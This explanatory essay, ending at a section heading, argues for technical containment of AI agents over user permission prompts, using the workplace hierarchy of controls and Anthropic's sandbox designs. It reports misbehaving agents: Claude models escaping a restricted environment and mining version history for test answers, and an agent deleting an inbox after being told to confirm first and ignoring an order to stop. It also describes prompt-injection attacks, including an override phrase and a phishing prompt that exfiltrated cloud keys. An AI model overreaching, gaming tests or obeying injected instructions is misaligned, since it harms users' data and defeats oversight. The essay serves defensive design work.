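# Containment or user vigilance: how to make AI agents safe for non-experts

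## AI agents and the hierarchy of controls

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, for example to run commands, edit files and send messages. Software companies now sell agents for office work as well as programming, so many users cannot tell what a given action will do to their computer. Designers can limit what the agent can reach, ask the user to approve its actions, or have a second AI model check them.

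Suppose an office worker asks a desktop agent to tidy a folder of invoices and email a summary to a colleague. Partway through, the agent displays this line and waits for the worker to allow or deny it:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

This command searches the current folder, and every folder inside it, for files whose names end in ".tmp" and deletes them without sending them to the recycle bin. Programs often leave such files behind, so the command is probably harmless. With ".pdf" in place of ".tmp", it would delete the invoices. A programmer would spot the difference immediately, but the office worker can't read either version. The command comes from *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that nobody should expect a non-technical worker to judge such a line.

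The worker is a non-expert only in the sense that they cannot reliably judge what a technical action will do. The same person may know better than anyone else in the firm which invoices matter.

### What agents do and how they cause harm

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, also from 2026, describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes photos of receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each one, picks out the vendor and the amount, assigns a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before it tries again. No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. This makes agents useful, but it also means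 nobody can check the whole sequence beforehand.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can access). The same model can be nearly harmless in one environment and dangerous in another. On an ordinary computer, it may be able to do most of what the user can. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has access to the user's files, the network and the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Connectors, or links to outside services such as email and cloud storage, extend an agent's reach beyond the machine. Agents also act fast. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

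Harm can start with the user, the model or an outside attacker. Some users mean to do damage, while others are just careless. Anthropic counts people who tell an agent to bypass a check that annoys them as careless. Telling an agent to "delete the old ones" in the invoice folder is also careless if tax law requires the firm to keep them.

A sensible request can still go wrong through the agent's own error. Futurism reported the account of Nick Davidov, a developer who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to "organize" his wife's desktop. The agent's script ran a deletion command on a folder it had treated as empty and wiped out nearly two decades of family photos. Davidov's expertise did not prevent the loss. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus to an agent assigned to renumber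 pages, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, a cloud storage service.

Even a competent agent can overreach, meaning that it goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a restricted environment to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. In its experience, more capable models make fewer mistakes but find more ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Better models alone therefore won't prevent overreach.

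Attackers mostly work through what the agent reads. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in that content to redirect the agent. Anthropic gives the example of an email in the user's inbox that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. An invoice would work just as well, because it comes from outside the firm and the worker has asked the agent to read it. A supplier's PDF could contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to attach the whole folder to the summary email. The worker could make an innocent request and see nothing wrong on the screen.

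The prompt in the invoice example is a permission prompt, a request for the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. In August 2026, an automated reviewer became the default on most plans, as Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The reviewer is a model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user.

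Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, regardless of what the agent or the user decides. The usual tool is a sandbox, an environment that gives a program access only to listed files and network addresses. The first version of Claude Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a strong form of sandbox that simulates a computer with its own operating system. The only parts of the disk the agent could see were a folder the user picked and Claude's own settings folder.

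Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic treats it as one of two components of an agent's risk, the other being how likely a failure is. In a sandbox that holds only the invoice folder, a bad deletion command can destroy invoices but not payroll records, even if the worker approves it. If the agent can also send email, the blast radius extends beyond the folder, because the agent could send the folder's contents anywhere.

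### The five levels and where they came from

Factories faced this choice long before software companies did. An employer can put a guard over a blade or tell people to keep their hands clear of it, and the hierarchy of controls is the ranking that safety specialists use to choose between measures of such different kinds. The best-known version comes from NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, and CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the public health agency to which NIOSH belongs, lists its five levels from the most effective to the least. Take a factory that sprays metal parts with solvent-based paint and so exposes its painters to fumes. It could act at any level:

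1. Elimination removes the hazard. The factory redesigns the part so that it needs no paint.
2. Substitution puts something less dangerous in the hazard's place. The factory switches to water-based paint.
3. Engineering controls are safeguards built into equipment or its surroundings, which work without the user's attention. The factory fits an exhaust hood that draws off the fumes at the spray gun.
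4. Administrative controls depend on people following rules, training, warnings or procedures. The factory rotates its painters so that nobody spends a whole shift in the booth.
5. Protective equipment is what the worker wears. The painters put on respirators.

CCOHS's *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from Canada's national centre for occupational health and safety, tells employers to start at the top of the hierarchy, assess what is feasible there, and move down until workers are adequately protected. For example, a factory that cannot do without a solvent would consider a ventilation hood before handing out masks.

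The hierarchy of controls developed largely from efforts to protect workers from dust and fumes. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, traces the idea to at least 1938, when the committee behind an American standard for protective equipment wrote that removing a hazard is obviously better than shielding the worker from it. In granite cutting, for example, the committee preferred removing dust with an exhaust system to letting it fill the air and then protecting workers' lungs. A 1947 textbook called respirators a last line of defence. In 1969 the American National Standards Institute told employers to keep the air clean by engineering means as far as feasible, and to use respirators where those means were not feasible or not yet in place. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal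 workplace regulator, copied that paragraph word for word into its first rules in 1971. For preventing accidents rather than illness, the National Safety Council's manual gave a similar order: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it, train people to avoid it, and finally issue protective equipment.

Machinery designers follow a shorter, three-step order from the international standard ISO 12100. They first make the design safe, for instance by lowering the force of a moving part or rounding a sharp edge. They then guard against the remaining hazards. Last, they use warnings and the manual to tell users about the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. The order omits shift rotation because that is up to the employer. A manufacturer may never meet the person who runs its machine, so beyond safe design and guards it can offer little more than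 information, and the maker of a desktop agent is in much the same position.

### Why the order runs from equipment to people

Measures near the top of the ranking keep working when nobody is paying attention. A blade guard still protects a worker at the end of a double shift. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that engineering controls work "day after day, hour after hour" without human supervision, so long as somebody maintains them. A respirator, by contrast, has to fit the worker, who has to clean it, put it on properly and keep it on. CDC says the lower two levels of the ranking require significant and continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.

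Safeguards can work much less well in use than on paper. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate that hearing protectors cut noise only about a third as much in real workplaces as in the laboratory. When OSHA inspectors measured overexposure to air contaminants, they cited the employer for faults in its respirator programme 40 to 70 percent of the time. Closer supervision is a limited remedy because people tend to behave better while someone is watching.

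Workers often have good reasons for the lapse. A respirator makes breathing harder and muffles conversation, and a worker paid by the piece may lose money by wearing one. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs. Reducing errors therefore requires changing that environment.

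The office worker with the deletion command is worse placed than the painter, who may neglect the respirator but knows what it is for. The office worker could read every prompt carefully and still have no basis for answering.

### Criticisms of the ranking

The hierarchy is a rule of thumb, and its supporters mostly present it as one. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) describes the five-level pyramid as one version of a flexible concept that specialists can adapt to the hazard. The levels and their ranking also vary. CCOHS mentions a Canadian standard that adds a level for alarms and warning signs between engineering and administrative controls, roughly where a permission prompt would fall. By 1985, OSHA usually gave engineering controls and safe work practices the same priority. A measure's level is therefore only a rough guide to how well it will work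 against a particular hazard.

The ranking may also transfer poorly to other fields. *Learning from high-risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of four English hospitals, examined 42 measures that clinical teams had planned against hazards in their own systems. On the NIOSH ranking, 35 of them counted as administrative controls and six as engineering controls. Much of the danger in a hospital lies in how people pass on information and patients, where there is no physical hazard to guard, though the teams may also have settled for weak measures. A ranking that puts five-sixths of the options in one low grade gives little help in choosing among them.

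Most hazards also need several controls at once, so using the hierarchy does not mean picking only one. In an example from CCOHS, a scissor lift replaces a ladder, which is substitution, but the workers on the lift still need training and a harness. The order still matters because, as the Office of Technology Assessment explained, a factory with an exhaust hood can keep respirators in reserve in case the hood fails, while one that relies on respirators from the start has no backup.

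A badly designed guard can be worse than a good procedure. According to the CDC, the most effective engineering controls are part of the original design, resist tampering, need little action from the user and do not make the work harder. A guard that operators must unbolt to clear every jam fails most of these criteria. They will probably leave it off, and by then the employer, relying on the guard, may have stopped training them to clear jams safely.

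Well-designed equipment also fails. A ventilation system, for example, removes nothing once its fan stops. Substitutes can turn out to be hazardous too. Industry once adopted carbon tetrachloride to replace petroleum naphtha, but CCOHS now lists it as a cause of cancer and liver damage, and as one of the chemicals that employers should replace. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that by 1985 some of carbon tetrachloride's replacements had also come under suspicion.

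Employers have objected mainly to the cost. When OSHA reconsidered its lead standard, it estimated that engineering controls would cost a group of industries nearly $130 million a year, compared with about $78 million if they could use respirators. For one proposed limit on asbestos, the figures were $134 million and $54 million. Nearly every safety professional in OSHA's rulemaking endorsed the hierarchy, but many said it did not apply to their own industry. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that the cheaper method is a bargain only if it protects people equally well, and that nobody had shown this under working conditions for many kinds of protective equipment. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what to do where the equipment does work, or where the hazard is small and engineering controls are expensive.

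### Evidence that compares the levels

For a long time the ranking rested mostly on professional experience. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) tested it broadly by reviewing 100 studies of 120 safety interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared a treated group with a control group before and after a change, and 54 followed injuries or similar measures over time. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did. Programmes that combined several measures had moderate to strong effects, particularly when they included engineering controls. Legislation and its enforcement had smaller effects, but on very large numbers of workers. Training alone did little, though the reviewers warned against concluding that workers can do without it.

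The most useful result for the design of agents is that engineering controls did best when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. Dyreborg and colleagues call this factor "decision-to-use". Even a well-made safeguard loses part of its advantage if somebody must remember to switch it on.

Dyreborg and colleagues rated about a third of the studies they reviewed as high quality, a quarter as moderate and the rest as low. Their search ended in July 2015, and the studies varied too much for them to pool the results for every type of measure. They also judged the evidence on administrative controls, safety campaigns and training to be limited or insufficient, so part of the apparent difference between the upper and lower levels may come from missing studies. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a review of existing reviews, did not supply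 the missing evidence, because the systematic reviews it found were few, narrow in scope and of varying quality. The order of the levels therefore has decent support, but how much any two levels differ in effectiveness is largely unknown. All of this research is about bodily harm at work, so applying it to deleted files and leaked invoices relies on analogy.

### Predictable mistakes and open questions

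Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the maker's instructions that the maker should expect from ordinary human behaviour, though the law has its own tests for it. Dobbe recounts the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida in 2016. The company stressed afterwards that drivers must stay engaged with their hands on the wheel, but federal investigators found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods. An office worker who clicks "Allow" on a line they can't understand, to get the invoices done, is just as predictable.

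Agent designers who accept the hierarchy as a starting point still must answer three questions. When can they rely on the user's judgment, given that some decisions, such as which invoices to keep, belong only to the user? How should containment vary with expertise, given that a programmer reads the deletion command easily and loses time to every restriction that protects the office worker? And which risks will good containment leave for rules, training and administrators to handle?

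## The case for containment first

In the invoice job, the agent might write ".pdf" instead of ".tmp", a supplier's PDF might carry a hidden instruction to empty the folder, or the worker might click "Allow" without looking. If the software that gives the agent access to the folder refuses every deletion, the invoices survive all of these, even if nobody notices what went wrong. Anthropic makes the same point about credentials, the passwords and keys that open other accounts. If they never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model looking for a shortcut or an attacker.

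Supervision is harder to get right, because the supervisor has to recognise each harmful action. Suppose an office worker catches nine harmful commands out of ten and judges each one independently. The chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. In general, a supervisor who misses a share *m* of harmful actions has a 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of missing at least one of *n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. Real supervisors don't judge each action independently. They will probably read more closely after a suspicious request and less closely by the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. But an agent that works all day still gives them many chances to miss a harmful action.

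Attackers can create those chances on purpose. Anthropic cites a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how well models resist prompt injection. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5 to 6 percent of the time. Later models may do better, but Anthropic doesn't expect protection inside the model ever to be complete, and concludes that it can't be the only defense.

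A boundary also has to hold every time, but repetition doesn't wear it out as it does a user. The operating system blocks the thousandth forbidden deletion exactly as it blocked the first. Once somebody finds a hole in a boundary, the company can close it for all its customers, but no update can restore a tired user's attention. Attackers with ample resources were also probing the standard containment tools long before AI agents existed. Anthropic found that these tools held up in its own products, while the parts that failed were ones it had written itself.

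Supervision helps least when the attack comes through the user. In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a request like "can you run this for me?" Most of the prompt read like routine setup steps, but one step told Claude Code to read the file that holds the user's keys to Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, despite working at the company that makes the agent. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs, though results from a single prompt can't show how often phishing works in general. The model's safeguards look for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. In Anthropic's view, only a limit on the environment would have stopped the attack, either a file boundary that kept the keys out of reach or an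 egress control, which restricts where the agent's environment can send data.

A permission prompt also can't protect users from anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review it, and the project contains a settings file with a command that runs automatically at startup. Claude Code read that file before it asked the developer whether to trust the folder, so even a very careful developer had no chance to refuse. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the answer. An agent can also act too fast for the user to stop it. One that deletes 48,000 files in 100 seconds, as in the case Fadilpašić reported, leaves even an alert user very little time to object.

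### Instructions and enforced limits

An agent can disobey even a clear instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. She understood the risk, had given the right rule in advance and noticed the problem as it happened, which is about as much as anyone could ask of a supervisor.

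Her rule failed because it was only text. The model inside an agent receives the user's instructions alongside emails, web pages and tool results, and generates its next action from all of them. It usually does what the user asked, but when it doesn't, nothing else in the system checks the action against the instructions unless someone has built a part to do so. For this reason, Anthropic groups together training, written instructions and classifiers (models that flag suspicious content) as measures that affect what an agent tends to do but not what it is able to do.

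An enforced version of the same rule would have operated outside the model. The researcher could have given the agent permission to read and label her messages but not to delete them. If the agent had still tried to delete the inbox, the mail service would have blocked it. Her order to stop was also only text, whereas an enforced stop would have cut off the agent's access. Anthropic gives each Cowork session its own token, a temporary pass with fewer permissions than the user's login, which can be revoked without affecting the login.

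Cowork's deletion prompt falls somewhere between an instruction and a limit. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that Claude cannot permanently delete a file until the user selects "Allow". The software enforces that pause, so it would have helped the researcher, who wanted a chance to say no. But the decision is still left to the user, and an office worker who cannot tell ".tmp" files from invoices may choose wrongly. The pause also does not apply when Claude works the mouse and keyboard directly.

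Containment-first therefore requires more than technical controls. For non-experts, it is important that a control still gives the right result when the user's answer is wrong.

### The hierarchy applied to the invoice folder

The surest way to remove an agent's hazards is not to run it. On 13 April 2026 CERT-FR, the incident-response centre of France's national cybersecurity agency, wrote that organisations should keep autonomous personal assistants off their workstations. According to MacSouverain's *Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026), the advice covers Claude Cowork and applies only until the product is stable and proven. Anthropic made a comparable decision about a whole model that same month, when it judged the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great to release it.

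A designer can also eliminate a single capability and keep the rest, using the requirements for prompt injection to help choose which one. Anthropic explains that such an attack works only if the agent reads content from outside the user's control and can do something harmful with what it reads. Taking away either condition makes the attack much harder. The invoice agent has to read suppliers' PDFs to do its job, but it doesn't have to send email. It could draft the summary and leave the worker to send it. If a hidden instruction had caused the agent to attach the whole folder, the worker would see an attachment they never asked for. They could judge whether it belonged there without understanding shell commands, because they know who the colleague is and what the summary is for.

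Substitution replaces a dangerous form of access with a less dangerous one. Cowork can attach a folder in three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. Read-only access is enough for the summary but not for the tidying. The no-delete mode allows both, provided that "tidy" means renaming files and moving them into subfolders. It would also block the command that began this report, even if the worker approved it. The agent may still be able to overwrite an invoice, so a cautious designer would give it a copy of the folder and no access to the original. Businesses already apply this reasoning to databases. Anthropic observes that they can deploy an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can change the live records.

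The virtual machine and the egress control are both engineering controls, but they protect against different losses. In the invoice example, the virtual machine protects the nearby payroll records, while the egress control keeps the invoices from being sent out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced sandboxing for Claude Code, argues that neither control is much use alone. An agent with limited file access but an open network connection could send out anything it can read. If only its network access were limited, it could alter the files that enforce that limit and then connect to anything.

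Warnings and training rank lower. Anthropic's help page tells Cowork users to make a dedicated folder for the agent, keep backups, watch for files or websites they never mentioned, and stop the task if something seems off. Anthropic also tells them that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command", conceding the main premise of the case for containment. The page advises users to avoid giving Claude access to sensitive files such as financial documents, which include invoices. A worker who followed that advice could not do the job, and many will presumably do it anyway, as people in both factories and offices tend to when rules forbid ordinary use.

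The factory analogy fits agents only loosely. A solvent is incidental to a painted part, so a factory can remove it and still sell the part. With an agent, the hazard is usually the useful capability itself. The ability to move and rename files lets an agent tidy them, but also lets it lose them. Elimination therefore reduces an agent's usefulness much sooner than it would disrupt a paint shop. The line between elimination and substitution is also hard to draw. Read-only access could count as removing the power to write or as replacing a risky kind of access with a safer one, though the distinction matters little.

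A more serious difference from workplace machinery is that capable models find undocumented ways around restrictions, and attackers adapt to whatever defences they meet. A machine guard that stops 99 accidents in 100 is very good, but a sandbox that blocks 99 routes out of 100 may be nearly worthless against someone who can try them all. This weakens the comparison with workplace safety, but it doesn't favour supervision, because people supervising agents face the same opponents and are less consistent than a sandbox.

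Protective equipment has no close counterpart for AI agents. Backups come nearest because they are the user's last protection against loss, and they recovered most of what mattered in the case of the law professor's syllabus. But backups repair damage rather than prevent it as a respirator does, and the hierarchy of controls has no level for repair. Repair deserves more weight with agents than with blades because a deleted file is easier to restore than a severed finger, though a backup can't undo a leak.

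Finally, the level of a control can depend on who sets it. A virtual machine is an engineering control, but in Cowork the user chooses which folder goes into it. A worker in a hurry could choose the entire Documents folder and expose everything in it. Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering controls worked best when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. By that standard, the strongest arrangement is for an administrator to list in advance the folders that users may share, which Cowork allows for business customers.

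### Three products and three boundaries

Anthropic has published the fullest account of a company applying this reasoning to its own products. It sells three products that let Claude run commands, and it confines each one differently.

| Product | Main users | Where commands run | What they can reach | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anyone who uses the chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session | Nothing about commands |
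| Claude Code | Developers | The developer's computer, inside a sandbox | Reads allowed, changes only in the project folder, no network by default | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork, original design | Office workers | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder | Which folder to share |

The chat service, claude.ai, has the simplest arrangement. Claude runs the code it writes there in a container, a sealed-off space on a server. The container uses gVisor, which adds a layer between the program and the server's operating system. It lasts for one session and then disappears with everything in it. No code runs on the user's computer, so even a destructive command cannot affect the user's disk. Anthropic is mostly concerned with protecting its own servers and protecting customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude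 has no lasting workspace and cannot see the user's files, so the office worker would have to upload each invoice and download the results.

Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine to be of much use. Anthropic first relied on permission prompts alone, which was reasonable because most developers can read shell commands and already install software from strangers several times a week. But within weeks Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as they answer more prompts. Even users who understood the commands had stopped looking at them.

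Anthropic then added a sandbox, using tools that come with macOS and Linux. Inside it, Claude can read files and change anything in the project folder, but has no network connection unless the user allows one. The operating system applies these limits to every command Claude runs and every program that command starts, so a harmful script can't escape them by launching another. Internet traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved addresses. If Claude needs something the sandbox blocks, the user is notified and decides whether to allow it.

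With a boundary around the project folder, the number of permission prompts fell by 84 percent, so a developer who used to answer 50 in a session would now answer eight. The tighter limit reduced interruptions, although people often assume that more safety means more of them. Without a boundary, any command might do damage anywhere, so the program has to prompt the user about nearly all of them. The boundary keeps the harm from most commands inside the project folder, so the program can run them without a prompt. The remaining prompts should also be more worth reading, because they tend to concern attempts to go outside the folder.

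The figure is Anthropic's own and measures approval prompts, not accidents. Anthropic doesn't break it down by task or type of user. The reduction also depends on how the developer sets up the tool. According to Anthropic's current manual page, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in the sandbox still go through the usual approvals unless the developer chooses a mode that lets them run without asking. The sandbox makes it reasonable to ask less often, but the developer still has to choose to do so. Anthropic goes further with containers, publishing a ready-made one for Claude Code so that developers can leave the agent to work unattended.

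According to the manual page, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file-editing tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), and the servers that link Claude to outside services all run outside it. A developer can take these exceptions into account, but an office worker who has heard that the agent is "sandboxed" would have no reason to suspect them.

### Inside the original Cowork machine

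When Anthropic designed Cowork, it decided that its approach for developers might not work for office workers, so the first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine.

When the worker started Cowork, the app created the machine with the virtualisation software built into Apple's and Microsoft's operating systems. The machine ran its own copy of Linux and had its own disk. From the inside, it looked like a complete but nearly empty computer. It also had its own list of running programs, so a command to display that list would not have shown the worker's browser or accounting software.

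The worker then chose a folder, and the app mounted it, making it appear on the machine's disk. Claude's settings folder appeared in the same way. Nothing else on the worker's computer was visible. The machine had no path to the rest of the computer's disk, so there was no access restriction for a clever command to bypass.

Mounting a folder can expose files outside it if the folder contains a symbolic link, a small file that points to another place on the disk. If the software checks that a path is in the approved folder before following the link, a link in the invoice folder could lead to payroll files. Anthropic advises following the link first and then checking where it leads. The boundary depends on this order, but users can't see on the screen which order the software uses.

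The worker's passwords and keys stayed outside the machine, in the computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store. The machine received only its limited session token, so an agent that fell for a hidden instruction could not have handed over the worker's saved passwords.

Claude ran inside the machine as an ordinary user of its Linux system, with no sign that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic used six isolation mechanisms. Two of them sat outside the machine's operating system and would have kept working even if Claude had gained complete control of everything inside. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal because it relied mainly on the outer two.

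The most important feature of the original Cowork was that nothing in the system could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a program with higher privileges sits outside the sandbox and decides whether to sandbox each command. This flexibility is useful to developers, but a persuasive injected instruction, or one click from a tired user, can get that program to run a command without the sandbox. The original Cowork had no such program, so the agent could not ask to leave the machine, the worker could not let it out by mistake, and an attacker who fooled both of them would have gained access to nothing beyond the folder.

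In the invoice job, this design would have limited the agent's ".pdf" deletion command to the mounted folder. With full write access, the agent could still have destroyed the invoices there, but payroll, family photos and everything else on the disk would have been safe. If the folder had been in no-delete mode, the command would have failed. If a supplier's PDF had contained instructions in white text to email the folder to a stranger, the agent could not have followed them unless the worker had connected a mail program.

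Anthropic acknowledges that last condition. The machine limited the agent to the folder only until the user added connectors, and a later attack got files out through an address that the egress control had approved. Its comparison of the three products nonetheless lists reliance on the user as not applicable to Cowork. That is right about commands, but the worker still decided which folder to share and which services to connect, and those two choices largely determined how much damage an attack could do. An office worker can at least understand these choices, since a non-expert can judge whether an agent should see the payroll folder much more easily than whether a line of shell code is safe.

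### Matching isolation to oversight

Anthropic draws a general rule from the three designs: "Match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight". It reasons that the same agent poses different dangers to different people. A developer who can read a command may stop it, but an office worker who can't read it won't, so the worker needs a boundary that doesn't depend on reading commands. The company considers both too little and too much isolation failures, because too little leaves non-experts with decisions they cannot make and too much gets in the way of experts who could manage without it. Anthropic wants administrators to set an absolute, always-on boundary where an exception would require expertise that the typical user lacks.

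The rule combines how much an agent can reach with who can extend that reach, though a designer can set the two separately. The Claude Code sandbox and the Cowork machine both confine changes to one folder by default. The main difference is that a developer using Claude Code can approve actions outside that folder, while an office worker using Cowork cannot. Read this way, the rule is mainly about exceptions, and it makes good sense because people should be able to lift a limit only if they can judge what will happen next.

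The argument is less convincing as a claim about how much containment experts need, and Anthropic's own evidence counts against it. Developers were the users who tired of prompts within weeks, and an employee of the company ran the phishing prompt. Expertise helps only while the expert is paying attention, and engineering controls are valuable because they don't depend on that. The strongest version of the containment view would therefore give everyone a boundary from the start and use expertise to decide who may open it. Anthropic moved in this direction when it added the sandbox to Claude Code because developers' oversight had proved weaker than it had hoped.

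The rule is also difficult to apply in practice, because Anthropic matches isolation to each product's typical user, and individuals vary. A programmer may use Cowork for expenses, and an accountant may try Claude Code because a friend recommended it. The accountant is in more danger, because Claude Code offers exceptions to its isolation on the assumption that its users can judge them. Tests of the rule would need to measure how well a designer can tell such people apart.

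Anthropic updated the article on 18 October 2026 but kept its opening argument and the order of its sections. The product had changed in the meantime. Cowork's tasks now run by default in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg, quoted in Willison (2026), *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, attributed the move partly to the battery and disk space that the local machine used. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, which describes the newer arrangement for administrators, shows that much of the original reasoning survived. The agent can open files only in folders that the user has connected. The keys to connected services never enter the sandbox. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass, and business customers on the largest plan start with no network access.

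Screen control is the exception, because when Claude operates the user's apps directly, it has no sandbox around it and can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders. Users have to approve each app first, so an important part of their protection depends on their own judgment, which is the wrong arrangement for office workers under the matching rule.

### Connected services and other companies' agents

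A virtual machine cannot protect an inbox stored on a mail company's servers. Once the worker connects email, calendar and cloud storage, most of what the agent could damage is outside any boundary on the computer, so containment has to be applied at the connection. Many agents reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and using outside tools. Every MCP request passes between the agent and a server, so a program placed between them can inspect the request and refuse it.

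Yan built one. When the agent asks which tools are available, the program passes each tool's name and description to a model, which labels what the tool can do, such as delete something, send something or spend money. When the agent later tries to use the tool, the program looks up the user's rule for that kind of action and allows the request, asks the user, or blocks it. If several rules apply, the strictest wins. If the label is missing or uncertain, the program asks the user. A rule against deletion could have kept the safety researcher's inbox intact even if her agent ignored her instruction.

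The program enforces the rule strictly, but the rule is only as good as the model's labels. Yan tested the labelling on 100 tools that the model had not seen, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The model gave exactly the same set of action labels as human annotators for 69 percent of the tools, and matched on the main action for 90 percent. If it confidently labels a deletion tool as something harmless, the ban on deletion will never apply to that tool. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, not what a particular request will do, so the program cannot distinguish deleting one advertisement from deleting the whole inbox. The tool descriptions come from whoever made the tool, who may be careless or dishonest. A virtual machine avoids these problems because it confines a command regardless of what the command means.

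Yan surveys several other proposals for narrowing an agent's access to services. Progent sets formal rules for which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Conleash reuses a past approval only for requests that stay within the same limits, so permission to email one colleague would not extend to emailing a stranger. AgentBound requires each server to declare its permissions in advance, much as phone apps do. Yan objects that nearly all of these express their limits in terms that suit developers, such as tools, inputs and permission scopes. Such limits could protect non-experts, but a vendor or an administrator would have to write them because non-experts could not.

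Other companies have adopted sandboxes, at least for programmers. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that by October 2026, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, the coding tool Cursor and Claude Code all had built-in sandboxes. One of its headings translates as "asking is not a boundary". According to Yan, Codex combines its sandbox with fixed rules and a choice of approval modes, which is close to Claude Code's arrangement. Competing companies settled on the same method, which is modest evidence that prompts alone were not working even for experts.

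Sandboxing in coding agents is poor evidence about agents for non-programmers. Anthropic confines its office agent quite differently from its coding agent, and a sandbox in Codex or Copilot does not show what OpenAI or Microsoft does for people who cannot read a command. Yan cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, which found that current systems often make users choose between repeatedly approving actions and trusting an automated review they cannot inspect, neither of which is containment.

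Buyers also have trouble comparing sandboxes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained that companies rarely document theirs thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Willison could assess such documentation himself, but the office worker has to rely on an employer's IT department, an outside tester or the vendor. Containment spares non-experts from judging every command, but an expert still has to check the sandbox. That can happen once, before anyone opens the invoice folder. Anthropic has published the code for the Claude Code sandbox, so outsiders can check that one.

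## The case for leaving decisions to the user

A virtual machine doesn't interpret what a command means, so it can't distinguish a harmful command from a routine one. Suppose the firm has moved its invoices into an accounting system and the worker wants the old PDF copies deleted. The ".pdf" version of the deletion command, which would have ruined the earlier job, is now correct. The folder, agent and command are the same in both jobs, and only the worker knows which job this is.

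Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, make the same point with the example of a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. If a company applied this rule to all its customers, it would block people who book through a small specialist travel service and be too loose for people who never want an agent to share their passport. Michael and Roesner conclude that permissions must vary from user to user and should be "correct, transparent, and accountable to users", though they still want software to enforce them strictly.

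An agent can also overreach within its permissions, which is hard to detect without knowing what the user meant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports an interview with a software practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and told it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. It had permission to edit all of them, so a sandbox around the workspace would not have stopped it.

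### Usefulness and the right to take risks

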